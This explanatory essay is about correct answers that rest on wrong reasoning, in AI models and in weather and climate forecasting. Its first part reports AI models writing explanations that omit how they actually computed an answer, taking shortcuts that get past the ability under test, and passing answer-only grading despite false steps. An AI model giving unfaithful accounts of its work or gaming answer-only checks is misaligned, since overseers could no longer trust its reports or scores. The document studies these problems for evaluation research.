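# Detecting Correct Model Answers That Rest on Wrong Reasoning

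## Why a correct answer does not show sound reasoning

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what text comes next. When asked a question, most current models write out some working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Evaluators measure these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. The usual score is final-answer accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's last answer matches the reference answer, however the model reached it. A high score can therefore come from working the answers out, or from false arguments or tricks that happen to suit the test.

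A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6 that appears above and below the line gets 1/4, which is correct. The same trick gives correct answers for 19/95 (1/5), 26/65 (2/5) and 49/98 (4/8). The pupil would get full marks on a test of these four fractions, even though striking out a digit is not the same as dividing by a common factor. On 12/24 the trick gives 1/4, but the correct value is 1/2. It works for only the first four of the 720 fractions with this layout, where the last digit of the top is repeated as the first digit of the bottom, no digit is zero, and the digits are not all alike.

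Much of the training of current models checks only the final answer, as the test does. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues describe the usual method in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025). The model writes a trace, meaning one complete solution from the first step to the answer. A separate program checks the answer, and training then makes traces that end in correct answers more likely. Because the program does not check the steps in between, nothing guarantees that they are true.

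### Four combinations of answer and argument

A model's answer can be right or wrong, and its reasoning can be sound or unsound. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) counted how often each of the four combinations occurred. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each work through, in numbered steps, 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. They recorded separately whether the final answer was right and which step, if any, was the first false one.

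| | No false step | At least one false step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right final answer | 130 | 24 |
| Wrong final answer | 0 | 83 |

An evaluator who looks only at answers gives the same credit to the 24 correct answers with errors in their reasoning as to the 130 without. The 24 make up about 16% of the 154 correct answers. The count of 24 is less certain than the count of 154, because an argument is harder to judge than an answer. Physicists and a pair of debating AI models labelled the solutions independently. Among the solutions that both had labelled, they agreed on whether the answer was right for 95.6%, but on whether there was an error for only 79.3%. The lead author had to settle the label himself for 16 of the 24.

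The zero follows almost entirely from the definitions, because if every step is true, including the last, the answer is true. In practice, some sound work is still marked wrong because answer keys contain mistakes. Of 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. They corrected the key or dropped the question before counting. In one dropped question, about metal fatigue, the key was based on a limit of ten million load cycles. A model that used the equally standard one million would have lost the mark for a reason unrelated to its physics.

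More cases also count as sound reasoning with a wrong answer if "sound" refers to the idea behind a solution and not to every step of carrying it out. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They asked for both the finished grid and the rule in words. When the puzzles came as images, all three models they tested stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Accuracy on these puzzles therefore understated how often the models found the rule, whereas the digit-cancelling pupil's correct answer hid a wrong method.

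### Flawed reasoning, unfaithful reasoning and shortcuts

People who say a model was "right for the wrong reasons" may mean any of three faults, which require different tests.

Flawed reasoning is a written argument with a false or unsupported step, whether or not its conclusion is correct. For example, a pupil is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12. The squares of the legs add up to 169, so the hypotenuse is 13 and the perimeter is 30. The pupil writes that 12² is 134, then makes a second mistake when adding 25 and gets 169 anyway. The pupil's final answer is still 30, although two of the written statements are false. Even so, the written work accurately shows what the pupil did, and the pupil used the Pythagorean theorem, which the question was meant to test.

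Reasoning is unfaithful when the written argument misstates or leaves out what produced the answer, even if every step of the argument is valid. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case in which Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Inside the model, something like a lookup table ("add something near 36 to something near 60") worked alongside components that calculate the sum. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is valid and gives 95, so a grader who checked the explanation line by line would find no error in it, even though it leaves out the lookup table.

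The two faults can also occur together. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that gives the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, and a few lines later adds 13 without comment. The legs are 5 and 12, so a reader who followed the text literally would get a perimeter of 33 instead of 30. The text contains a false step and omits whatever corrected it. The paper's definitions somewhat blur the line between soundness and faithfulness. They list soundness among four conditions that a faithful explanation must meet, but the paper also grants that a model can itself reason badly, in which case a faithful report of its reasoning would be unsound. It seems cleaner to keep the two separate, so that an accurate report of bad reasoning counts as faithful.

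A shortcut is a way to the answer that avoids the ability the question was meant to test. The idea is older than chains of thought. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collected examples from image recognition, including a network that recognised cows by the grass they stood on. Another network predicted pneumonia from chest X-rays partly by identifying the hospital from a metal token in the scan and using how common pneumonia was there. It performed worse on scans from new hospitals. Neither network produced any written reasoning that could be flawed or unfaithful.

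Language models can take shortcuts openly in their written reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) discusses a question that asks for six consecutive prime numbers whose product is a given 32-digit number. In its written solution, the model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until one set matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the model used a numerical search instead of the number theory that the question was supposed to test.

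To decide whether a trick is legitimate, they ask whether it replaces the essential step, whether it bypasses the tested ability rather than merely differing from the reference solution, and whether the argument establishes the answer or only shows that a guess fits. The same technique can be legitimate or not, depending on how it is used. For example, trying out candidate roots of an equation is legitimate if trial is an accepted method and the search covers every possibility. Recalling a likely answer and checking it against one condition is not legitimate if other candidates would also pass.

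By this standard, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the tested models' correct answers counted as shortcuts. Individual verdicts can be debatable, as in the prime-number case. A whole number has only one prime factorisation, so a matching product does prove the answer. The remaining objection is that the model did not solve the problem the way the question's author intended. Whether that is a fault depends on what the evaluator wants to learn from the question.

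In a less debatable case, from the puzzles of Beger and colleagues, the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4, which received the colours as code numbers, proposed sorting the least frequent codes and returning the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right output on the test grid. On another puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro also used the arbitrary code numbers in a rule that fitted every example, but it failed on the test grid.

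### What the accuracy figure adds together

For the purpose of a calculation, call a solution sound if its steps hold and it uses the ability under test, and unsound otherwise. Accuracy is then a sum of two terms:

accuracy = P(sound) × P(correct given sound) + P(unsound) × P(correct given unsound)

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes the same sum as p·α + (1 − p)·β, where p is the chance of a correct chain of thought, α is the chance of a right answer after a correct chain, and β is the chance of a right answer after an incorrect one. A benchmark reports only the total, not p, α or β.

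Suppose one model reasons soundly on 80% of the questions, gets all of those right, and gets the rest wrong, so it scores 80%. A second model reasons soundly on only 50% and gets all of those right, but on the other half it uses a shortcut that works 60% of the time. It also scores 80% (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6). If both models are then tested on new questions where the shortcut works only 10% of the time and nothing else changes, the first still scores 80%, but the second falls to 55% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1). On the original test, three in eight of the second model's correct answers came from the shortcut, which could not be detected from its score.

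If a solution counts as sound when it has no false step, the same calculation can be done with real numbers from the physics solutions of Yeadon and colleagues. About 55% of the solutions had no false step, and all of those were right. Of the 107 with a false step, 22% were right anyway. Overall accuracy was therefore 65%, which is the figure a leaderboard would show. The formula does not include unfaithfulness, so every term would stay the same if a model gave a false account of the same computation instead of a true one.

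Wen and colleagues conclude from this algebra that rewarding only the answer should still make sound chains of thought more common if α is greater than β. Sound chains then reach right answers more often than unsound ones, so they earn more reward on average. But an unsound chain that happens to reach the right answer still earns as much as a sound one. The assumption that α exceeds β also looks doubtful in an experiment by Kambhampati and colleagues. They trained small models to solve mazes, pairing each maze with a search record from a different one. Further training on correct answers improved the models' solutions, but very few of the search records the models wrote were valid.

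Wen and colleagues also propose a stricter score that counts a success only if the chain of thought and the answer are both correct. It needs a grader that can recognise a bad argument. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested three models as graders, including the one Wen and colleagues had used, and none reliably caught the reasoning errors.

### The dispute over whether the reasons matter

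Researchers disagree about whether an evaluator should care if a correct answer rests on wrong reasoning. Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* draws on interviews with researchers on several sides.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wants to judge models by what they achieve. He said the aim is to solve problems that matter and to speed up science, and he finds it "more productive to talk about what they can do" than to look for reasons to discount their achievements. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and OpenAI reported that outside mathematicians had checked the proof. This result is strong evidence for his view, because the conjecture is false regardless of what happened inside the model.

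Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who worked on the coloured-grid study, accepts part of this. She compares reasoning models with AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, which relies on statistical associations that nobody can spell out and seems to work. A model that did as much for mathematics could be worth having too, provided that people verify its output. But she also wants "the right answer for the right reason", because people need grounds to trust these systems in fields where they can't verify the output. The model that fell from 80% to 55% is a simple example of what worries her. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, similarly wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not that is called "reasoning".

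Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University objects to calling a trace reasoning at all, good or bad, and refers to such text as "mumblings". His working hypothesis is that a model does "approximate retrieval" from its training data, which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this view, the intermediate text helps because it makes a good answer more likely to come next, and its meaning may be incidental. He points to experiments in which models did well when irrelevant or meaningless text replaced the intermediate steps. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* repeats his earlier remark to the magazine that in general it is impossible to tell whether a system solved a problem by reasoning or from memory.

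This is the most radical of the three positions and, on present evidence, the least settled. Some of its best support comes from small models trained on mazes, and everyone Quanta Magazine interviewed conceded that such findings may not apply to the newest systems. Bubeck holds the opposite view, that the model reasons as a human would, and he invited the reporter to read the chain of thought that OpenAI had released. Reading it would not settle the question either, because, as Smithsonian Magazine noted, OpenAI published a "rewritten summary" and withheld the original output.

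Kambhampati is closer to Bubeck on the practical question than one might expect. He and his colleagues write that trust in a solution should come from checking the solution, not from reading the trace. How far that advice applies depends on the field.

Checking an answer without knowing how the model found it goes furthest in mathematics, where the answer can itself be an argument. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of code with no paper to explain them, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The code is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library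 endorsed the result the next day. Nobody had to know how Claude came upon the ideas. In such cases, the formal statement may still not match the theorem that people have in mind. A reader of Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow about an earlier AI proof, thought a wrongly encoded statement was more likely than a bug in Lean.

Software is the next strongest case because anyone can run a program, but a program that passes its tests may still fail on inputs nobody tried, as the digit rule does on 12/24. A benchmark question with a numerical answer is a weaker case still, because the check works only if somebody already knows the answer, and people mostly consult a model when they don't know it.

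In medicine and law, an answer often can't be checked by running it or comparing it with an answer key, or the outcome arrives too late to help. Barez and colleagues warn that a model's written explanation of a diagnosis may omit the spurious correlation that produced it. They also used a model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and found that 21.7% based central claims on the assumption that the text accurately describes the model's computation. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did so, though the sample is small. Patients and clients are less able than researchers to notice a problem. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who could not verify a solution themselves were more likely to accept a wrong answer when they saw the model's trace, or a summary of it, than when they saw the answer alone.

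## How weather forecasters came to test mechanisms as well as scores

Weather forecasters recognized the limits of a single accuracy figure long before anyone tested a language model. At first they improved verification, their term for comparing forecasts with what then happened, by splitting the score into parts. Once computers simulated the atmosphere, forecasters also began to check the simulated physics, because a model could match the observations through errors that cancelled out.

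### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps ran an experiment in tornado forecasting. Working from weather maps, he declared conditions in each of 18 districts favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes over the next 8 or 16 hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results for all months:

| Forecast | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
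| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| "No tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

The monthly figures in Murphy's history add up to the same four counts. (He corrected one of Finley's printed totals, from 549 to 540.)

Finley judged himself by the share of correct forecasts, which was (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a person who forecast "no tornado" every time, without looking at a map, would have been right 2,752 times out of 2,803, or 98.2%.

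Gilbert's comparison discredits the score, but it doesn't show that Finley knew nothing about tornadoes. Finley forecast 28 of the 51 tornado occasions, a hit rate of 55%. No tornado followed 72 of his 100 "tornado" forecasts, a false alarm ratio of 72%. Someone who always forecasts "no tornado" has a hit rate of zero and an undefined false alarm ratio, because they never give a warning.

Gilbert also proposed a score that allows for luck. If Finley had scattered his 100 warnings at random over the 2,803 occasions, he could have expected 100 × 51 / 2,803 hits, which is about 1.8. Gilbert subtracted these lucky hits from the real ones, and also from the number of occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed:

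(28 − 1.8) / (28 + 72 + 23 − 1.8) = 0.216

A perfect forecaster scores 1 on this measure. Random guessing scores 0 on average, and so does saying "no tornado" every time. Later meteorologists reinvented the measure, and it is now often called the equitable threat score.

In November 1884, the logician C. S. Peirce took a different approach. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made a share *i* of the forecasts and that someone guessing at random had made the rest, saying "tornado" with a fixed probability *r*. Together they would catch a share *i* + (1 − *i*)*r* of the tornadoes and raise false alarms on a share (1 − *i*)*r* of the tornado-free occasions. Subtracting the second share from the first leaves *i*. For Finley's forecasts, *i* is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.523.

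Within five months, the same table had produced scores of 0.966, 0.216 and 0.523, all calculated correctly. Gilbert's and Peirce's scores differ mainly because of the 72 false alarms. Gilbert compared them with the 28 hits, so they lowered his score a lot, while Peirce compared them with the 2,752 tornado-free occasions, so they barely affected his.

Pooling the months also hides the fact that Finley did better in one part of the test than he would have by never forecasting a tornado. In March, a tornado followed only 6 of his 43 warnings, and his accuracy was 94.3%, well below the 98.3% he would have got by never forecasting one. But in his 8-hour forecasts for May, a tornado followed 8 of 10 warnings, and his accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 97.5% for never forecasting one. Ten warnings are too few to prove that he had improved.

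M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician who had devised his own chance-corrected score, concluded in 1888 that the real mistake was averaging success over different kinds of prediction. He wrote that correcting such averages for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

### Two ways to read the same table

Köppen, writing in Germany in 1893, thought that expressing the worth of a prediction in one number was almost as impossible as doing so for a person or a nation, and he preferred to print the whole table. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, built a general method on the same idea, starting from the joint distribution of forecasts and observations. This distribution gives the share of occasions on which each forecast occurred with each outcome. For Finley's forecasts, the shares are 1.0% hits, 2.6% false alarms, 0.8% misses and 95.6%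 correct forecasts of "no tornado". Every score above can be calculated from these four shares, so they contain all the information needed for verification once one has decided which occasions to pool.

Write *f* for the forecast and *x* for what happened, and read the upright bar as "given". The joint distribution then factors in two ways:

p(*f*, *x*) = p(*x* | *f*) × p(*f*)

p(*f*, *x*) = p(*f* | *x*) × p(*x*)

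Murphy and Winkler call the first the calibration-refinement factorization and the second the likelihood-base rate factorization. With Finley's numbers they look like this:

| | Conditional part | Other part | Product for a hit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration-refinement | A tornado followed 28.0% of "tornado" forecasts and 0.9% of "no tornado" forecasts | 3.6% of forecasts were "tornado" | 0.280 × 0.036 = 0.010 |
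| Likelihood-base rate | "Tornado" was the forecast on 54.9% of tornado occasions and 2.6% of the others | A tornado occurred on 1.8% of occasions | 0.549 × 0.018 = 0.010 |

A farmer who has just heard a warning needs the first row, which puts the chance of a tornado at 28%, about thirty times the chance after a forecast of "no tornado". The second row shows how well Finley could tell tornado weather from other weather, independently of how common tornadoes were.

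The two conditional parts can differ widely, and one can change while the other stays the same. Suppose Finley had moved to a region with ten times as many tornadoes, and had caught the same share of them and raised false alarms on the same share of occasions without a tornado. A tornado would then have followed 82% of his warnings, even though he would have been no better at reading a weather map.

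Yeadon and colleagues sorted physics solutions by whether the answer and the argument were correct, and their results can be read in the same two ways. About 16% of the right answers came with a false step, and 22% of the solutions with a false step reached the right answer. An evaluator deciding how far to trust a right answer needs the first figure.

### Two forecasters with the same score

Many forecasts today are probabilities, such as a 70% chance of rain. The usual measure for them is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% has a squared difference of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't.

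The score splits into three terms, and Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that a whole family of scores splits in the same way:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To compute the terms, sort the occasions into groups with the same stated probability.

- The reliability term is the average squared gap between the probability stated for a group and the share of that group on which it rained. Confusingly, a reliable forecaster has a low value here, and zero is best.
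- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of rainy days and the overall share. It is large if different forecasts go with different weather.
- Uncertainty is *c*(1 − *c*), where *c* is the overall share of rainy days. It depends on the weather alone.

Köppen illustrated missing resolution by comparing two sets of temperature forecasts for Hamburg in the summer of 1883. In the set made a month ahead, cold weather followed 50% of the "warm" forecasts and 54% of the "cold" ones, so the weather hardly varied with the forecast. In the set made daily, cold weather followed 8% of the "warm" forecasts and 95% of the "cold" ones.

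Now take two imaginary forecasters who cover the same 100 days, with rain on 50 of them.

| | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts | 50% every day | 90% on 50 days, 10% on the other 50 |
| Rain | 50 of 100 days | 35 of the "90%" days, 15 of the "10%" days |
| Reliability term | 0 | 0.04 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.25 |

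The cautious forecaster is perfectly reliable but tells the listener nothing about any particular day. The bold forecaster exaggerates but can partly distinguish wet days from dry ones. A listener who learned to treat "90%" as 70% and "10%" as 30% would bring the bold forecaster's score down to 0.21, but no such adjustment would improve the cautious forecaster's score.

The same arithmetic explains how Finley lost to a constant forecast of "no tornado". If his "tornado" counts as 100% and his "no tornado" as 0%, his Brier score is 0.034, which is 0.019 for reliability, minus 0.003 for resolution, plus 0.018 for uncertainty. The constant forecast scores 0.018, almost all of it uncertainty, with no resolution. If Finley had said "28%" instead of "tornado" and "0.9%" instead of "no tornado", the reliability term would have fallen to zero and he would have won with a score of 0.015. This score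 is somewhat generous, since the two percentages come from the same forecasts they are used to rescore. Still, it suggests that his main fault was overstatement and that he had real information about tornadoes.

### What makes a forecast good

JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, an online guide written by meteorologists, summarises a 1993 essay in which Murphy distinguished three kinds of goodness. A forecast has quality if it matches what happens, value if it helps someone make a better decision, and consistency if it matches the forecaster's best judgement.

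A high-quality forecast can have little value, such as one of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. A model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots does badly on most standard measures, yet may be very useful to the person who has to write the public forecast. Murphy recounts that Nichols argued in 1890 that a probability too low to justify an ordinary forecast may justify a tornado warning, because so much more is at stake. Whether 28 correct warnings justified 72 false alarms therefore depends on how much of a burden a warning was to people in 1884, which the table does not show.

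A poorly chosen score can reduce consistency by rewarding forecasters for stating something other than what they believe. A forecaster who thinks a tornado has a 20% chance, and who is scored on accuracy, does best to say "no tornado". The Brier score removes this incentive. If the forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Scores with this property are called proper.

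Consistency is the closest of Murphy's three kinds to what the AI literature calls faithfulness, because both depend on whether a statement matches the belief or reasoning behind it. But consistency covers only the conclusion, so a forecast can be consistent even when the forecaster's sincere belief rests on a bad argument.

The factorizations and the Brier terms use only pairs of forecasts and outcomes, so an evaluator can't learn from them how anyone arrived at a forecast. Peirce had made it a principle that two methods are equally successful if they produce the same four frequencies in the long run, whatever the methods consist of.

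One contemporary, Hazen, disagreed. He argued in 1892 that an expert should verify a forecast from the map on which the forecaster had based it, "and not from subsequent maps". He wanted to grade the forecaster's inference, regardless of how the weather turned out. Most of the others preferred numbers, partly to keep personal judgement out of the result. Hazen's method also needed a trusted expert for every forecast, and nobody could directly observe which features of the map had influenced the forecaster.

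### Errors that cancel out

A computer model of the atmosphere is easier to inspect than Sergeant Finley's reasoning because every simulated quantity is available, but it can also be right by accident in more ways. The model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. Cloud droplets and raindrops are far smaller than a box, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas called parameterizations. They tune adjustable numbers in these formulas until the model's output resembles observations.

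Suppose clouds cover 40% of a region and reflect 75% of the sunlight that falls on them, or 30% of all the sunlight over the region. A model in which clouds cover 75% of the region and reflect 40% of the light also gives 30%, so a modeller who compares only the totals will find nothing wrong. If the modeller corrects the cover to 40% without also correcting the reflectivity, the total drops to 16%, and fixing one error has made the output less accurate.

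*Recent progress and review of issues related to Physics Dynamics Coupling* (2016) describes this hazard, which modellers call compensating errors. The review explains that tuning adjusts a model's parameters to offset errors unrelated to those parameters, so one error can hide another. Fixing one of them in a mature model may then make the final result worse.

*Process-Oriented Evaluation of Climate and Weather Forecasting Models* (Maloney, Gettelman and colleagues, 2019) reports that AM4, an atmosphere model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton, had relatively small errors in daily mean temperature over many land areas. But its daily maximum was 1 to 4 °C too cold over most land, while its daily minimum was about right or slightly too warm. Averaging over the day partly hides both errors.

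Some of the discrepancy came from the comparison itself. Weather stations measure temperature 2 metres above the ground, but AM4's "2-metre" temperature is for a level 2 metres above a point roughly two-thirds of the way up the vegetation. Air near the ground usually cools with height by day and warms with height at night, so this mismatch would produce errors like those observed. Readings at 2 and 9 metres from 12 stations in New York State suggest that the mismatch isn't the whole explanation, because at many of these stations the model's temperature differed from the 2-metre reading by more than the 9-metre reading did.

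Compensating errors are one source of a wider problem called equifinality, in which different mechanisms fit the same data. In an example from Maloney and colleagues, the climate models examined reproduced the total rain and snow from storms outside the tropics about as well as a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather from observations and a model. But the models differed markedly in how much of the total came from their formulas for convection, the rising of warm, moist air, and the totals alone could not have revealed this.

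Equifinality matters most when someone uses a model under new conditions. In the invented example, if the region loses cloud from a fifth of its area, the real clouds cover 20% and reflect 15% of the sunlight, but the unchanged model has clouds covering 55% and reflecting 22%. Golaz, Horowitz and Levy showed the same effect in a real climate model in *Cloud tunings in a coupled climate model*. They built two alternative versions of CM3, another model from the Princeton laboratory, with different cloud settings that produced the same desired balance of radiation. The present-day climate was nearly the same in all the versions, but the warming since pre-industrial times differed markedly. It differed because the settings changed how cloud water turned into rain, which governed how strongly air pollution cooled the simulated climate through its effect on clouds.

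A weather forecaster learns tomorrow whether today's forecast was right, but nobody can verify a climate projection for 2100 in time to use it. Climate modellers therefore need another reason to trust their projections, and the obvious candidate is realistic physics.

### Process-oriented diagnostics

Maloney and colleagues belonged to a task force that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration set up in 2015 to develop tests of a model's physics, which they call process-oriented diagnostics. Each diagnostic measures a specific physical process, or a behaviour that emerges from several processes, that scientists suspect controls how well a model simulates an observed phenomenon. The stated aim is to "ensure that models produce the right answers for the right reasons".

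Their main example of the wrong reasons concerns tropical weather that varies over weeks, above all the Madden-Julian oscillation, a large pattern of cloud and rain that travels east along the equator. Many models simulate it poorly. Citing three earlier studies, Maloney and colleagues note that changes that improve this variability often make other parts of the simulation worse, including the model's long-run average climate (its mean state).

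They say that such improvements come "seemingly" for the wrong reasons because there are two possible explanations. A modeller may have strengthened the oscillation with an unrealistic adjustment that damages the average climate. Or the adjustment may be correct, and may have exposed another error that the old, faulty formula had offset. In both cases one score goes up and another goes down, so somebody has to measure the process to tell them apart.

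The diagnostic for warm rain shows how this works from start to finish. Warm rain forms in clouds without ice, when droplets collide and merge until they are heavy enough to fall. *Process-oriented evaluation of warm rain process in global models with satellite observations* (Suzuki and Jing, 2017) describes this process as a key "tunable knob" in climate modelling. The same process separated the versions of CM3.

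The hypothesis is that rain becomes more common as cloud droplets grow, so clouds with small droplets should seldom rain. To test this, Suzuki and other researchers combined data from two satellite instruments. The radar on CloudSat sends pulses down through a cloud, and raindrops return a much stronger echo than cloud droplets. The other instrument, MODIS, measures how opaque the cloud is and how large the droplets near its top are. The researchers sorted clouds into three classes by droplet size (5 to 10, 10 to 15 and 15 to 20 micrometres). For each class, they plotted how often echoes of each strength occurred at each depth in the cloud.

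In the satellite data, the pattern moved fairly steadily from no rain in the smallest class to rain in the largest. The researchers then made the same plots from the output of climate models. AM4 and a Japanese model, MIROC5, tended to produce rain too readily, even from clouds with small droplets. This is more useful to a modeller than a wrong rainfall total, because it points to a particular part of the code. The researchers traced the error to the cloud formulas, especially autoconversion, the rule for when cloud water becomes rain.

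The natural change is to have the rule start rain only when droplets are larger. This brings the simulated rain closer to the satellite data, but it also makes polluted clouds hold their water longer and reflect more sunlight. Polluted air contains more particles for water to condense on, so its clouds have more and smaller droplets, which are less likely to rain out under the changed rule. Maloney and colleagues report that models constrained in this way tend to cool so strongly in response to pollution that they no longer reproduce the observed temperature trend of the past century or so.

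So the model gets the historical warming right only when its rain is unrealistic. Maloney and colleagues infer that errors are compensating "at a fundamental level". The inference seems sound, but the diagnostic exposes only one error, and locating the error that offsets it is harder. A modelling centre that has to release a working model might reasonably keep the unrealistic rain for now.

### From a diagnosis to a better model

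Many diagnostics give less direct guidance on how to fix a model than the one for warm rain. The diagnostic for the Madden-Julian oscillation is based on the hypothesis that winds push the pattern eastward by carrying moisture, so a model needs the right average distribution of moisture. Across about 25 models, those with a more realistic moisture pattern over the islands between the Indian and Pacific Oceans also simulated the oscillation's eastward movement more realistically, with a correlation of about 0.8.

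That is strong support for such a simple measurement. But the models being compared differ in hundreds of other ways, and some third feature could cause both the moisture and the movement. A modeller also can't learn from the comparison which formula to rewrite.

Neelin, Krasting and colleagues (2023), several of whom are members of the same task force, acknowledge in *Process-oriented diagnostics* that the step from a diagnostic to specific guidance for revising a model "can be substantial", even when a physical hypothesis lies behind it. Developers may well learn more from a diagnostic than from a performance score and still not know what to change. The paper also describes a tension in organising the work, since scientists who are free to invent diagnostics produce more original ones, while modelling centres want tools that fit their existing routines.

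One of their remedies is to combine diagnostics with perturbed physics experiments, in which modellers alter one part of a model and rerun it. If changing the moisture in a single model also changes the movement of the oscillation, that is much stronger evidence of a causal link than a correlation across 25 models. They also recommend including staff from the modelling centres in the groups that design the diagnostics, so that they can object early to tests whose results nobody could act on.

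Passing a diagnostic is weaker evidence than failing one. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) proves that a simulation that starts from the true state and obeys the true equations will pass every process diagnostic, but one that passes a given set may still break the equations. A test of how long an oscillation takes, for example, will miss an error in its size. The paper also points out that these diagnostics measure what the physics produces, such as the arrival time of a wave. Seen this way, testing a mechanism means checking many smaller outcomes that are harder to get right by accident. Forecasters can run the same kind of test on AI weather models, which learn from data and may contain no formula for rain.

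Recent work tries to catch compensating errors during tuning. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026) points out that no setting of the adjustable numbers can repair a formula of the wrong form. If modellers tune anyway, they may improve the temperature while making the rainfall worse. The method splits a search over 34 adjustable numbers into many searches over two at a time, finds the variables with the largest errors that tuning cannot fix, and leaves them out of the fit. In a test on an atmosphere model, it substantially narrowed the range of plausible settings and matched satellite observations better than the default settings. Leaving out a badly simulated variable keeps the tuning from compensating for its error elsewhere, but a modeller still has to find and rewrite the faulty formula.

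## Physical tests of AI weather models

A conventional forecasting program keeps its simulated air close to physical balance because its code includes the equations that govern the atmosphere. Most AI weather models include no such equations. Their developers train a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, on pairs of past weather maps, the second often 6 or 24 hours later than the first. Training adjusts the numbers until the network turns the first map of each pair into something close to the second. To produce a ten-day forecast, the network runs repeatedly on its own output.

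*Pangu-Weather* (2022) presented Huawei's model of the same name as the first AI system to forecast more accurately than physics-based programs. The model was also more than 10,000 times faster. Huawei trained it on data from 1979 to 2017 in ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The paper measured accuracy mainly by root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical size of the gap between forecast and reanalysis.

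Part of Pangu-Weather's lead came from how Huawei set up the comparison. *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) points out that Pangu-Weather's forecasts started from ERA5, which uses observations from up to six hours later than the starting data of ECMWF's own forecasts. When both models started from the same data, Pangu-Weather, a network without equations, was about equal to the world's best physics-based model for three days and marginally better from then until day 10.

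Meteorologists therefore had to check again whether a good score came from correct physics. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, describe physical balance as innate in a conventional model and as an "acquired trait" in an AI model. If a conventional model breaks a balance built into it, its developers know that the code contains a mistake. An AI model may satisfy the same balance in every tested case and still break it in a new one.

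### Three kinds of realism

People mean different things when they call AI forecasts unrealistic. *What is a realistic forecast?* (Ben-Bouallègue, 2026) distinguishes three meanings, modeled on Murphy's three kinds of forecast goodness.

| Kind of realism | What the evaluator asks | Notation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | How close was this forecast to what happened? | V = v(xᵢ, yᵢ) |
| Structural | Do forecasts and observations have the same statistics? | D = d(X, Y) |
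| Physical | Do the laws of nature allow this forecast? | F = f(xᵢ, K) |

Here xᵢ is the forecast for one occasion and yᵢ is the matching observation. X and Y are characteristics of many forecasts and many observations, such as their average or variability, and K is established scientific knowledge. The evaluator chooses the functions v, d and f. For example, v could be the squared error and d the difference between two averages. The third formula contains no observation, so an evaluator can reject a forecast on physical grounds before observations are available.

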